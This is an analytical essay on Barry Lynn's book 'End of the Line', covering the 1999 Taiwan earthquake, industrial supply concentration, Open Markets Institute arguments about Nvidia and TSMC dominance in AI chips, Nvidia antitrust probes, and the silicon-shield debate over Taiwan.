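# Barry Lynn's "End of the Line" and the concentration of AI chip production

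## The 1999 Taiwan earthquake and the argument of "End of the Line"

*End of the Line* (2005) is a book by Barry C. Lynn, an American journalist who now heads the Open Markets Institute, a Washington group that campaigns against monopoly. Lynn argues that companies and governments let the production of vital parts become concentrated in so few places that a local accident could stop factories around the world. His first example is an earthquake that struck Taiwan in September 1999 and cut off American computer makers from some of their chips. Taiwan's factories matter even more today because they also make most of the processors that train and run AI models.

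Lynn came to the subject as executive editor of Global Business, a magazine for managers of multinational companies. He first set out the idea in *Unmade in America*, a 2002 essay in Harper's Magazine, and then expanded it into the book. He told the competition-policy magazine ProMarket that the earthquake "clued me in to the fact that America has a monopoly problem".

Chip companies used to both design and manufacture their own products, but by the late 1990s many did only one or the other. A fabless company designs chips but owns no factory, or "fab". A foundry manufactures chips that other companies have designed. The largest foundry is TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company. In 1999, TSMC and its local rival UMC both had plants in a science park at Hsinchu, in northern Taiwan. Nvidia, the best-known designer of AI chips, is a fabless company and a TSMC customer.

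A fabless company can have little contractual claim on its supplier. *Supply Chain Shocks and Firm Productivity* (Berger and Tomy, 2025) quotes a regulatory filing that one such company, Silicon Image, made nine days after the earthquake. The company told investors that it relied on TSMC for all its chips and had no long-term supply agreement, so TSMC had no obligation to it beyond each purchase order.

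### What the earthquake stopped

The magnitude 7.6 earthquake struck in the early hours of 21 September 1999 and killed about 2,500 people. Its epicentre lay 110 kilometres south of Hsinchu. Lynn summarises what followed in *Built to Break* (2012), a journal article that updates the book. The foundries escaped damage, he writes, but chip exports stopped for about a week, until workers restored power to Taiwan's airports. Within days, assembly lines in Asia and the United States began to shut down. Reviewing the book for The American Prospect, Mark Levinson retells its account of how Dell and Hewlett-Packard closed lines and laid off workers. Dell's executives had barely known that they depended on TSMC, because Dell's suppliers bought the chips.

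Lynn's statement about the foundries is roughly right for the two big companies. TSMC (1999) announced on the day of the earthquake that its buildings and its power, water and air systems had withstood the shock. UMC's *Initial Inspection Shows No Apparent Damage To Fabs After Earthquake* (1999) reports broken quartz furnace tubes and a few fallen ceiling tiles, but no apparent damage to machines. Both companies had customers to reassure, so an outside account is useful. According to the trade magazine Semiconductor Digest, TSMC's cleanrooms stayed intact, but observers from an industry association found damaged cleanrooms at other plants. Few foundries had bolted their equipment to the floor.

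Lynn's short version also leaves out that the factories themselves had no electricity, so the airports were only part of the problem. TSMC had a quarter of its usual power on the third day and all of it on the fifth. Its output of wafers, the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into chips, was 20 percent of normal on day five and 90 percent on day eight. UMC estimated that it lost a quarter of its September revenue.

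The harm to computer makers is harder to determine. In the 2002 essay, Lynn wrote that worldwide orders for electronics fell 7 percent in October 1999. In the book, as quoted in Salon's *Our house of cards*, he wrote that world output was 7 percent below predictions. These are different quantities, and output is the better measure of a supply failure.

News reports from that October describe milder effects. In *Dell 3Q to feel pinch*, Moore (1999) quoted a Dell spokesman who said that "availability isn't an issue"; Dell's problem was a 25 percent rise in memory prices. Compaq expected delays to "a few thousand PCs" out of millions, according to CNNfn's *Compaq may delay PCs* (1999). The chip designer AMD fared worse. It had produced 350,000 motherboards for its new processor, about 150,000 fewer than it would normally expect, according to Moore's *Chip woes worse?* (1999). Neither of Moore's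 articles mentions a closed assembly line, though companies had reason to play down their difficulties. An analyst also told Tech Monitor that some parts had been scarce since the summer.

Berger and Tomy offer the most systematic evidence. They identified 103 American high-technology manufacturers with suppliers in Taiwan and compared them with the rest of the sector. On the day of the earthquake, shares in the manufacturers with Taiwanese suppliers fell 4.6 percent on average, against 1.4 percent for the others. The affected companies then cut capital spending and research, and their productivity rose 10 to 11 percent relative to the comparison group. Competitors that bought their parts elsewhere avoided the rise in costs. The earthquake seems to have been costly for one set of companies, but it came nowhere near halting the whole industry. Taiwan had only 17 percent of the world's wafer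 capacity in 1999, although it dominated the production of chips made to order.

Lynn's larger claim, made in 2002, was that large parts of the world economy could have stood still for months if the earthquake had been slightly stronger or a few miles closer to Hsinchu. TSMC has since reduced that danger. Fortune (2024) describes anchored equipment, dampers that cut the shaking of buildings by 15 to 20 percent, and an early warning system. Electronics360 reported that after a strong earthquake in April 2024, only one TSMC fab had some water damage, and the others resumed work after inspections. These measures do little to protect production from a blockade.

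### How an industrial crash happens

Lynn uses the term "industrial crash" for a shutdown that spreads through many companies or countries after one source of a component is lost. In such a crash, a large share of the capacity to make some "keystone" component sits in one region or even one factory, a natural or political disaster cuts that place off, and buyers have no substitute ready. Lynn argues that the lack of a substitute separates an industrial crash from a financial one, because one dollar can replace another, but a computer maker that lacks a particular chip usually cannot fit a different one.

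Lynn argues that the industrial system of the early 1990s was protected against such a shock in two ways. Most advanced countries made most of their vital goods themselves, and most large manufacturers either made their own parts or bought the same component from two or more independent suppliers, a practice called multiple sourcing. As a result, a fire that stopped one company rarely stopped its whole industry.

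Lynn blames two political decisions for removing the walls. The first came in 1981, when the Reagan administration changed antitrust enforcement. Officials had previously tried to keep at least three or four companies competing in each product. Under the new rules, managers could consolidate almost at will if they made a basic case that consumers would benefit. Mergers followed, and many manufacturers stopped making their own parts. General Motors and Ford spun off their parts divisions, Delphi and Visteon, expecting them to supply rival carmakers as well. Customers still saw many brands, but those brands increasingly bought from the same suppliers.

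The second decision concerned trade. Lynn's model of good policy is the American response to Japan in the 1980s. By 1986 Japanese companies held 75 percent of the world market for DRAM, the standard type of computer memory, while the American share had dropped from 70 percent in 1978 to 20 percent. The Reagan administration imposed quotas and tariffs and funded a research consortium, but it let American computer makers keep buying abroad. Some production returned to the United States, and much of the rest moved to South Korea, Taiwan and Germany. In effect, Lynn says, Washington had limited how much of an industry one country could hold. It stopped doing so in the mid-1990s, with the creation of the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the opening of trade with China.

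TSMC is his leading example of what came next. Lynn says the government of Taiwan worked with TSMC and UMC to build extremely large foundries, and that this "brute application of capital" captured a dominant position in certain specialised chips. More than twenty integrated companies around the world had previously made these chips, but by the late 1990s production was concentrating in a single city. Lynn treats this as a state's bid for control, though economies of scale and TSMC's business model are rival explanations.

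The dates do not fit as neatly as Lynn suggests. By his own account, American trade policy was already pushing chip production towards Taiwan in the 1980s. He also cited a 1993 explosion at a Sumitomo Chemical plant in Japan, according to *Book Launch -- End of the Line* (2005), the Wilson Center's summary of his talk at the Washington research institute. The explosion destroyed half the world's capacity to make a resin for chip casings, and memory prices doubled. That was milder than a shutdown, but it shows that production was already concentrated before the WTO opened.

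Levinson and Salon's reviewer both thought that the book blamed Bill Clinton too much for changes that many politicians and companies had wanted. *Built to Break* divides responsibility between Reagan and Clinton, and Lynn (2024) also faulted officials of both parties in Senate testimony.

### Two pairs of disasters

Lynn compares disasters in Japan from before and after production became concentrated, to show that concentration made the difference. In February 1997 a fire destroyed machinery at Aisin Seiki, the only source of a brake valve that Toyota used in all its vehicles. Toyota had two or three days' stock, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Toyota Group and the Aisin Fire*. It had to close its main production operation, and output fell about 70,000 vehicles below plan. Nissan, Honda and Mazda kept working because they did not share the supplier.

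In July 2007 an earthquake damaged the factories of Riken, which made piston rings costing about $3. This time Toyota and eleven other car and truck makers stopped production. The Japan Times Weekly's *Automakers resume production* (2007) reported that their combined loss was likely to exceed 110,000 vehicles, and that Toyota expected to lose about 55,000 of those. Toyota therefore lost somewhat less than it had in 1997, but more companies stopped with it, as one would expect from Lynn's argument.

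Lynn overstates some details. The plants closed three days after the earthquake, not within hours, and Riken was not the only producer. According to a US diplomatic cable published in Scoop's *Cablegate*, it supplied half of the piston rings that Japanese vehicle makers used, which was evidently enough for its shutdown to stop their plants. A second producer is of little help to a carmaker whose engines need Riken's rings, so the number of suppliers in a market can be a poor guide to how safe each buyer is.

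Other companies made Aisin's valve at short notice, but nobody could quickly copy the specialised designs and manufacturing methods that Riken's rings required. That helps to explain why the carmakers had to wait for Riken, but not why all twelve depended on it.

The second pair is weaker evidence. Lynn writes that Japanese production fell 3 percent in the month after the 1995 Kobe earthquake, with minimal effects abroad. After the 2011 Tohoku earthquake and tsunami, he writes, industrial output fell 15.3 percent overall and 13.5 percent outside the disaster zone, and world car production dropped about 30 percent for more than three months. He cites no source for these figures. His explanation centres on Renesas, which combined the microcontroller businesses of Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric and NEC. One of its factories supplied plants in many countries with the small chips that control car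 systems.

The disasters differed greatly in size, which weakens the comparison. Tohoku was a magnitude 9 earthquake, against about 7 at Kobe, and it brought a tsunami and a nuclear accident. The loss of power stations caused electricity shortages far from the coast, so some of the fall outside the disaster zone had nothing to do with missing parts. Hendricks, Jacobs and Singhal (2020), in *Stock Market Reaction to Supply Chain Disruptions*, note that the Tohoku disaster had been called the most significant disruption ever for global supply chains. In Lynn's favour, the Tohoku coast had much less industry than Kobe, and power cuts in Japan cannot explain why factories stopped in Europe and America. The comparison supports the direction of his claim but cannot show how much of the difference came from concentration.

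### Why companies live with the risk

Lynn argues that sharing a supplier with rivals weakens managers' incentive to find a second one, despite the danger of relying on a single source. A manufacturer that stops production alone loses sales to its rivals. When every rival depends on the same source, they all stop together, and nobody gains an advantage by paying for a backup. He quotes an executive who admitted to the Financial Times that a disaster in the Chinese province of Guangdong would halt his firm's production, but added that "all our competitors would be in the same position".

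The reasoning is sound, but it does not describe 1999 very well, because many competitors of the affected companies were buying elsewhere. Companies can also knowingly accept this kind of risk when their competitors do not share it. Toyota bore the cost of the Aisin fire alone, reviewed its practices and kept them, because it judged that the savings from doing without second plants and warehouses outweighed the loss.

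Those savings came partly from just-in-time supply, in which parts arrive as the factory needs them and almost nothing sits in storage. In 2005 Lynn listed this practice among the causes of fragility, but by 2012 he was arguing that reporters were wrong to blame it, because Toyota already worked this way in 1997 and the damage still stayed within one company. The Open Markets Institute's *The Open Markets Primer on Economic Interdependence, Industrial Supply Chains, and Shocks* now says that just-in-time is not the problem, "although it can accelerate the shock".

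This probably understates the value of inventory. A footnote in *Built to Break* explains that American plants also depended on Riken but kept running through the 2007 stoppage, because its rings travelled by sea and two to three weeks' supply was always on the way. Computer makers commonly held 60 days of inventory or more in the mid-1990s, by Lynn's own figures, and Dell later cut its stock to four days. Sixty days of the right chips would have covered a one-week halt in Taiwan. *Financial performance of supply chains after disruptions* (Papadakis 2006) found that Dell, which built computers to order, began to suffer losses very soon after the earthquake. Stocks are a good defence against a short interruption, but they would only postpone the shutdown if a foundry were lost for a year, and Lynn is right to emphasise concentration in that case.

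### The remedies and their critics

Since he did not expect companies to solve the problem themselves, Lynn wanted the law to make them. He presented four measures at the Wilson Center in October 2005:

- The United States should take no more than 25 percent of a key product from any one country.
- Companies should have to buy from two or three suppliers.
- Antitrust enforcement should become stricter.
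- Managers should have to disclose how far they depend on particular sources, so that investors can judge the risk.

In his review, Levinson instead describes the quarter limit as a ceiling on one company's share of any American market, with a separate limit on imports from a single nation. He also lists a guarantee of workers' right to organise unions.

The effect of the import cap depends heavily on what counts as a "key product". Berger and Tomy calculate that Taiwan supplied 13.4 percent of American semiconductor imports in 1998, while Malaysia, the largest source, supplied 22.1 percent. A 25 percent limit on chips in general would therefore have changed nothing before the earthquake. To reduce the dependence that worried Lynn, regulators would have had to cap much narrower categories, such as made-to-order chips, and keep revising those categories as the technology changed.

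Most reviewers found Lynn's diagnosis more convincing than his proposed remedies or his tone. Kirkus Reviews called the book "well-reasoned" but saw "some pie in the sky" in it, and Publishers Weekly warned that some readers might find Lynn "excessively alarmist". The Washington Post's reviewer compared the book favourably with Thomas Friedman's *The World Is Flat*, which argues that shared supply chains prevent war, a theory Lynn rejects.

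At the launch, Paul Magnusson, a BusinessWeek correspondent commenting on the talk, predicted stiff opposition to both the antitrust and the sourcing proposals. He pointed to "Buy American" rules for military purchases, which had caused problems when American suppliers could not meet a sudden demand for armour in Iraq. Audience members asked whether compulsory double sourcing would raise costs and whether insurers could carry the risk instead. They added that some industries depend on large scale.

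Lynn replied by stressing antitrust and the need to spread risk, and said the United States could persuade every company doing business there to accept a double-sourcing standard. The Wilson Center's summary includes no direct answer from him on cost or insurance. In 2012 he wrote that the reorganisation "will pay for itself" through stronger competition, but he gave no estimate. He and Magnusson also disagreed about whether WTO rules would let the United States act alone. Lynn relied on the national security exception, which Magnusson thought too narrow to cover a general rule on how companies choose their suppliers.

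## Lynn and Open Markets on TSMC, Nvidia and AI computing

Lynn's argument about shared suppliers seems to apply well to AI chips, because most AI companies depend on processors that Nvidia designs and TSMC manufactures. Lynn and his colleagues at the Open Markets Institute have campaigned on AI since 2023, mainly against the companies that design the chips and rent out computing power, and have written much less about the factories that make them.

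### The case from 2023 to 2026

In the Open Markets Institute's *AI in the Public Interest* (2023), Lynn and his colleagues Max von Thun and Karina Montoya argued that a few large technology companies already controlled the resources that AI developers need. Google, Amazon and Microsoft held more than two-thirds of the world market for cloud computing, the renting of computers in remote data centres. When one of these companies also invests in an AI developer, as Microsoft did in OpenAI, it can favour that developer over rivals that rent its computers.

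According to Iyer (2023), in *The AI Supply Chain*, the three authors wrote that Nvidia had a "near monopoly" in designing the chips used to train large AI models, and that TSMC, which manufactures those chips, had a 90 percent market share. This is the closest Lynn comes to describing AI the way he described computer makers in 2005, as a whole industry relying on one foundry.

The remedies in the 2023 report, though, have little to do with foundries and would not change where chips are made. The report lists a threat to "resilience and security from extreme concentration" among the harms of monopoly, but its immediate proposals concern cloud computing, data, copyright and mergers. It proposes separating cloud businesses from the largest platforms and regulating them as public utilities, banning powerful platforms from discriminating between customers, and undoing some of the investments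 and partnerships through which those platforms have gained influence over AI developers.

On 5 June 2024, Lynn testified on behalf of himself and the institute to a Senate subcommittee on competition policy. In his written testimony, *A Political Economics of Security, Stability, and Peace*, he warned of "extreme concentration of industrial and computing capacity". He named TSMC only when he recalled the 1999 earthquake. He then extended the argument from factories to data centres, saying that companies were also increasingly concentrating data storage and computing in single locations, even though the modern world relies on both.

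Lynn pointed to the Cold War to show that governments can prevent this. In the 1950s the Pentagon made defence and electronics companies spread their factories into southern and western states, out of range of Soviet bombers. It later helped design the internet so that messages could travel around any damaged part. Lynn argued that the government had once treated the physical layout of industry and communications as a matter of national security, and should do so again for cloud computing.

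He therefore asked Congress to act on concentrated capacity in cloud storage, computing services and AI, adding that rapid progress in AI was "only increasing the need to act". He also wanted competition agencies to recognise that their decisions help determine how complex systems are physically built, and to enforce what he calls bright-line rules, meaning fixed limits on concentration that leave little room for case-by-case argument.

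Lynn does not mention Nvidia or AI chips in the testimony. His list of chokepoints that still lacked a plan includes electronics components and materials, but not foundries. He may have thought Congress had already dealt with foundries, since he praised its votes to subsidise chip production as antimonopoly measures.

The Open Markets Institute next addressed the Trump administration, which was preparing a national plan for AI. Its *Submission to the Office of Science and Technology Policy's Request for Information* (2025), which does not name Lynn as its author, links market power and security more directly than the 2023 proposals did. The institute argued that whole societies become vulnerable to foreign attack as hospitals, banks and government services come to rely on a handful of AI companies. It warned that large companies can create "single points of failure" when they buy start-ups,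 hire away their staff or sign partnerships that work like mergers.

Its remedies again focused on computing services. The institute wanted regulators to block harmful mergers and partnerships, and to break up companies where necessary. It also wanted the government to fund public computing capacity, perhaps as a network of smaller facilities that could keep some services running if a large cloud company failed. The public facilities would still need chips, and the institute did not propose a second source for them.

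### Two newsletters on chips

Two of Lynn's colleagues wrote directly about chips in February 2026. *OpenAI's RAMpage* (Colville, 2026) examines the letters of intent that OpenAI signed in October 2025 with Samsung and SK Hynix, two of the three largest makers of DRAM. The letters would reserve 900,000 wafers a month for several years, or about 40 percent of world DRAM production. Reportedly, neither supplier knew about the other's deal.

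Colville reported that the two suppliers raised their prices by around 60 percent at the end of 2025 and planned a further 90 percent rise in early 2026, which together would roughly triple the price. Memory prices had only doubled after the 1993 explosion at Sumitomo Chemical, which Lynn cited as an early warning. This time a boom in data centres, rather than an accident, had made memory scarce, and one buyer had claimed a very large share of it. Makers of phones and personal computers, who have much less money than AI companies, had to compete for the rest.

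The legal case against OpenAI is less clear than the economic harm. Sandeep Vaheesan, the institute's legal director, suggested that the purchases could raise concerns about predatory bidding, in which a company buys up an input to make it scarcer or more expensive for its rivals. OpenAI planned to take the wafers before they were cut and processed into finished chips, which Colville thought might point to stockpiling. But he accepted that OpenAI may simply have foreseen a shortage and ordered early. No competition authority had announced an investigation when he wrote. He also attributed only part of the tripling in prices to OpenAI.

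Two weeks later, FitzGerald (2026) asked in *Google's Proprietary AI Chips and a Playbook for Stopping Private Equity* whether the cloud companies' own chips would weaken Nvidia. Google has its Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), Amazon has Trainium and Microsoft has Maia. Google had used TPUs to train its Gemini models, which showed that an alternative to Nvidia could work. FitzGerald still expected little relief for smaller AI companies, because they could rent TPUs through Google's cloud but could not buy them.

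Renting also creates dependence. Developers have to adapt their software to a particular chip, so a company that has done this for TPUs would face high costs if it moved to another design. It would also rely on a competitor, since Google sells its own AI services. FitzGerald cited a finding by Britain's competition authority that fewer than 1 percent of cloud customers switch provider each year.

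The alternative is to pay Nvidia's prices. FitzGerald gave an estimate that Nvidia's Blackwell chip costs $6,400 to produce and sells for up to $40,000. That gap overstates the profit because production costs exclude research and software, but Nvidia's overall gross margin of 73.4 percent is also very high. FitzGerald wanted rules that make switching easier, but he doubted they would be enough while the same companies design chips, run clouds and own stakes in AI developers. He did not discuss who manufactures the chips.

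### How much of the link Lynn makes himself

Lynn has explicitly connected the 1999 earthquake with the danger of concentrated production and the need to act on cloud computing and AI. He has also co-written a report that describes the positions of Nvidia and TSMC. The reader has to infer that TSMC's AI chips are today's equivalent of the parts that computer makers lost in 1999, and that losing its factories would cut off Nvidia and its customers together. Even where the testimony cites *End of the Line* in its main text, the subject is Boeing's power over its suppliers.

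The inference is fair. Lynn's general principle, stated in an appendix to the testimony, is that no industrial system ever needs to depend on a single point of failure, and AI chips are an obvious case. But he has not worked out how the principle would apply to them, such as how many foundries there should be or who should pay for the extra ones.

His colleagues' other work on AI has mostly addressed different issues. The Open Markets Institute's *Engineering the Cloud Commons* treats cloud computing as critical infrastructure controlled by monopolies. *AI and Market Concentration*, by von Thun, Radsch and Nie, says that concentration in AI endangers security, among other things, but it mainly criticises the dominance of large technology companies. The institute's AI programme page, *Envisioning and Governing AI in the Public Interest*, names Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and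 OpenAI as the powerful companies leading the change, but no chipmaker. Its November 2026 report, *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway*, is about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for their users.

The closest successor to the 2005 book is the Open Markets Institute's programme on "resilient world systems", which still warns of cascading industrial crashes. Its recent publications deal with railways, container shipping and other industries rather than chips. Lynn spoke in Brussels in January 2026 and, according to Colville's newsletter, argued that Europe needs strong legal enforcement to develop rivals to the dominant American corporations.

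### What the market shares measure

Several figures of around 90 percent appear in this debate, but they refer to different markets. The 2025 submission puts Nvidia's share of the market for graphics processing units (GPUs) at 90 percent, and describes GPUs as the chips that allow data centres to be "optimized for AI". It cites a Yahoo Finance story whose headline refers to the "GPU market" in the third quarter of 2024. That market includes graphics cards for gaming computers and excludes AI processors that are not GPUs, such as Google's TPUs, so the 90 percent figure does not measure Nvidia's share of AI chips.

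FitzGerald's figure of "some 85%" is the better one because it refers to AI chips. He does not say whether it is a share of chips sold or of revenue, or whether it includes processors that Google and Amazon make for their own data centres. Since Nvidia's chips are expensive, its share of revenue could be well above its share of computing power. The figures in the two publications measure different things, so the fall from 90 percent to 85 percent is not evidence that Nvidia has lost market share.

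TSMC's position is stronger still. Fortune (2026) reported that the company produces more than 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, including chips that aren't for AI. Stanford University's annual AI Index, quoted in the Taipei Times (2026), found that TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips. *TSMC: King Of Data Center AI* (2025), an opinion article in Semiconductor Engineering, put the company's share of logic chips for AI data centres at "essentially 100%". Logic chips do the calculations, so this figure excludes memory.

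Memory has more suppliers, led by Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States, and Chinese companies are trying to catch up. The 40 percent in Colville's article is the share of world output that one customer planned to reserve, not any supplier's market share.

Three suppliers offer more protection against an accident than one, but they can still cooperate to raise prices. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, notes that collusion is less likely where one company leads, because the leader can often earn monopoly profits legally. The risk is higher in mature markets with a few similar competitors. In the 2000s, the authorities acted against a cartel of makers of DRAM memory chips.

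### Market power and physical fragility

The word "concentration" covers two dangers that need different remedies. One is market power, which lets a company raise its prices or dictate terms because its customers have no good alternative. The other is physical fragility, where losing one site or supplier stops production. Lynn treats the two as closely connected, but a market can have one problem without the other.

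Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared percentage shares of all the companies in a market. If five companies design AI chips and each has 20 percent of sales, the index is 5 × 20², or 2,000. But if all five use the same foundry, losing it stops all production. If a single company designs every chip but splits its orders equally between two independent foundries, the index is 100², or 10,000, the highest possible score, yet losing one foundry stops only half of production.

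A second foundry does not necessarily reduce the average loss. If each foundry has a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year, a market with one foundry has a 1 percent chance of a complete stoppage. With two independent foundries, that chance falls to 0.01 percent, but the chance of losing half of production is 1.98 percent. The expected loss is 1 percent of output in both cases. The second foundry protects buyers against losing everything at once, which is the event Lynn worries about. This calculation doesn't hold if one earthquake or blockade could stop both foundries.

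The same reasoning applies to Nvidia's rivals. With 85 percent of the market, Nvidia alone contributes 7,225 points to the index. If customers moved to other designers until five companies had equal shares, the score would fall to 2,000, and prices would probably fall too. But TSMC makes AMD's GPUs and the AI processors of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI as well as Nvidia's chips, according to Semiconductor Engineering's article. OpenAI is developing its processors with the chip designer Broadcom, and Engadget's *OpenAI's recent chip deals heap more pressure on TSMC* describes the added demand on the foundry. Amazon and Google, at least, have developed chip design rather than manufacturing, although Iyer writes that they and Meta are developing their own manufacturing.

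An AI company that switched from Nvidia to Google's TPUs would therefore escape Nvidia's prices but still depend on TSMC. FitzGerald is right that TPUs and Trainium show Nvidia's monopoly is not inevitable, but they do not make the supply of AI chips much safer.

Open Markets has a good reply, that regulators should apply the same test at every stage of production. The concentration index for AI logic chips is close to 10,000 when measured across foundries instead of designers, so a regulator who looked at that stage would see the danger immediately. Lynn's idea of antimonopoly policy also extends well beyond antitrust to include trade rules and public investment, which can influence a foreign foundry beyond the reach of an American merger case.

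The institute could add that market power makes physical fragility worse. Lynn defines an industrial crash partly by the lack of a substitute, and software that works on only one company's chips leaves its users without a substitute even when other chips are available. If Google's supply of TPUs failed, its customers could not simply move to Nvidia. Rules that make switching easier would therefore lower prices and also help in an emergency, unless the emergency also stopped Nvidia's production.

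Lynn's point about incentives is also relevant to Nvidia, which has less to fear from a shutdown at TSMC while its main rivals depend on the same foundry. Nvidia could apparently afford a backup. If using a second foundry doubled the cost of producing a Blackwell chip to $12,800, Nvidia would still keep 68 percent of a $40,000 price after production costs. Breaking up Nvidia would not change its incentive to rely on TSMC, and smaller designers with thinner margins might find a second foundry harder to afford.

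These replies successfully defend the principle, but they also reveal a gap in the institute's proposals. Its remedies for AI since 2023 mostly address cloud companies, mergers and access to computing. They could reduce market power considerably and still leave one foundry making almost all AI chips.

A possible change in the memory business could reduce one of the two dangers while increasing the other. According to Parekh (2026), in *TSMC, the 'Fed of AI', Eyes Memory*, The Information reported in November 2026 that TSMC was considering making an advanced type of DRAM at Nvidia's request. A new supplier would give buyers more choice during a severe shortage. But the company that already makes nearly all the processors would then also make some of the memory, and if TSMC made both in Taiwan, one disaster could interrupt the supply of both.

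### Antitrust inquiries into Nvidia

The US Justice Department is examining Nvidia's market power in several areas. Hess (2026), in *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition*, reported in late October that a years-long investigation of the company's broader business practices was still open.

A newer inquiry concerns Groq, a start-up that designed chips to compete with Nvidia's. In December 2025 Nvidia licensed Groq's designs and hired its top executives, including its founder, Jonathan Ross, who had helped design Google's first TPU, but did not buy the company. Large acquisitions normally require advance notice to competition authorities, while a licence combined with new hires may not. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* that officials are asking whether Nvidia chose this arrangement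 to avoid a review. FitzGerald put the value of the deal at $20 billion, whereas Kitson (2026), in *US investigates Nvidia deal with Groq over possible antitrust violation*, gave $17 billion.

Open Markets had warned about this kind of deal before the inquiry became public. Its 2025 submission described partnerships that work as mergers, and in February 2026 FitzGerald cited the Groq agreement as a sign that alternatives to Nvidia were disappearing. The inquiry shows that officials also took the issue seriously, though it does not prove that the agreement was illegal.

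The department is also reviewing Nvidia's $12.9 billion purchase of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, describes the concern as control over a key distribution point for AI. If Nvidia owned the site, it might be able to steer developers towards software that works best on its chips, which would strengthen the lock-in that FitzGerald described.

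In mid-November the news outlet Semafor counted three Justice Department proceedings that could affect Nvidia, including an antitrust investigation, according to Seyfferth (2026) on the German site Dr. Web. The antitrust questions reported so far concern Nvidia's conduct and its deals. Even if the department won on all of them, Nvidia and its main competitors could keep ordering their chips from TSMC.

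## Does dependence on Taiwan deter war or invite coercion?

Lynn treats dependence on TSMC as a danger, but others think it helps keep the peace. If a war over Taiwan would ruin China's economy along with everyone else's, Chinese leaders have a strong reason not to start one, and moving production elsewhere could weaken that reason. Lynn has argued against this view since 2005.

### The Dell theory and the silicon shield

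The best-known version comes from the newspaper columnist Thomas Friedman. In *The Dell Theory of Conflict Prevention*, a chapter of *The World Is Flat*, he proposed that two countries will never fight each other while both belong to the same major supply chain, such as Dell's (Friedman, 2007). He reasons that manufacturers would take their orders away from a country at war and would be slow to return, a loss he compares to an oil well running dry.

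Friedman offered the theory "with tongue slightly in cheek" and warned that it does not make war obsolete. He claimed only that governments would think harder before a war of choice, because it would cost them perhaps ten times as much as it would have a decade earlier. He gave no calculation for that figure.

Friedman's main example was the 2002 crisis between India and Pakistan. American companies that relied on Indian computer services began to look for alternatives, Indian executives warned their government, and India stepped back. Friedman conceded that Pakistan's nuclear weapons also restrained India. He considered Taiwan the most important test, and pointed to the December 2004 election, in which voters denied a majority to the party that favoured independence. Neither case shows how much the supply chain influenced the outcome.

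The silicon shield is the idea that the world's need for Taiwan's chips protects the island. Friedman quotes the journalist Craig Addison, who used the phrase in a newspaper essay in 2000. Addison warned that a Chinese attack would cut off much of the world's supply of computer hardware and wipe trillions of dollars off the value of technology companies. The shield could deter China both because China would lose chips and trade and because the United States would have a reason to defend the island. If China learned to make its own advanced chips, only the American reason to defend Taiwan would remain.

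### Lynn's replies

Lynn (2005) answered Friedman in *War, Trade and Utopia*, an essay for The National Interest. He began with Andrew Grove, the chairman of Intel, who had said in 2001 that a break in trade around the Taiwan Strait would be the "computing equivalent of Mutually Assured Destruction". Lynn thought the comparison misleading because losing computers is much less frightening than nuclear war, and because Washington and Moscow had managed their standoff, while nobody was managing the supply chain.

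Deterrence also works only on people who make decisions. Nobody chose the 1999 earthquake, so fear of the consequences could not have prevented it.

Lynn argued that even when disruption is a choice, the people with the power to disrupt production may not want it to continue. A political faction might damage the economy to weaken its own government, as opponents of Hugo Chávez did when they stopped Venezuelan oil exports in 2002. Someone in Taiwan might threaten disruption to advance independence. A Chinese government facing a recession might turn to nationalism and accept the loss of trade.

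The most important reply for Taiwan is that dependence can be one-sided. Suppose a break in trade would cost one country 2 percent of its income and its partner 8 percent. Both would rather avoid the break, but the first country can threaten it more credibly and use the threat to demand concessions. Lynn feared that Beijing could use such an advantage for "carefully calibrated coercion" of the United States.

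Lynn therefore wanted at least 75 percent of the capacity that supplies the United States to be outside the reach of "Chinese authorities or Chinese arms". This rule covers territory that China might take as well as territory it holds, so Taiwan's factories would count towards the 25 percent allowed within China's reach. TSMC's share of AI chip production would far exceed that limit.

Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, later reached a similar view of one-sided dependence. For *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability*, Martin, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) ran an exercise in which American officials and industry representatives responded to a Chinese attempt to unify with Taiwan. They concluded that the side better able to withstand the loss of Taiwan's chips has the advantage. Dependence could deter China if the United States and its allies hold that advantage,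 but if China holds it, Beijing could act with less fear of interference. The United States never gained the advantage in the exercise, whether unification was peaceful or contested. Because the players were American, the exercise is better evidence about American options than about how Beijing would judge them.

### Steel, rare earths and Russian gas

Lynn's main historical example is the First World War. In the 2005 essay, he wrote that Germany went to war knowing that Britain had outsourced production of shell-grade steel to German companies. British armies ran short of artillery shells until American steel filled the gap. The National Interest's *From War to Tug-of-War* rejects comparisons with 1914, arguing that European powers traded finished goods and did not outsource production to each other. Lynn's steel case would be an exception, but he does not show that steel influenced Germany's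 decision to fight.

Examples of coercion without war are easier to find. Lynn says that shortly before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, China cut off North Korea's oil at Washington's request to quiet its government. In a better-known case, the Suez crisis of 1956, the United States withheld financial support for the pound until Britain agreed to leave Egypt.

Lynn's 2024 testimony also lists China's 2010 embargo on shipments to Japan of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. HumanProgress, a website that defends free markets, argues instead that new suppliers and substitutes quickly weakened China's leverage. Yet China restricted rare earth exports again in April 2025, in response to American tariffs, and announced further controls that October. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes how South Korea then set up a supply task force and Australia backed new mining and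 processing projects. These responses suggest that markets had not solved the problem after 2010.

Russian gas is Lynn's example of dependence as a temptation. Carraway, writing for the US Marine Corps University, reports that Russia cut its gas supplies to the European Union by roughly 80 percent in late 2022 and found other buyers. The historian Chris Miller used the same case to question the silicon shield in a Council on Foreign Relations interview, *The War Over the World's Most Critical Technology*. He said that Germany had expected trade to make Russia more peaceful, but that Russia chose to ruin the future of its gas industry. The case shows that interdependence failed to prevent a war, but it is weaker evidence that Germany's dependence tempted Russia to start one.

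The comparison with Taiwan is also imperfect. Russia owned the gas and could turn the supply off and on, but China does not own TSMC and would have to blockade, seize or destroy its factories to cut off the chips. China can turn supply off and on only for goods that it produces itself.

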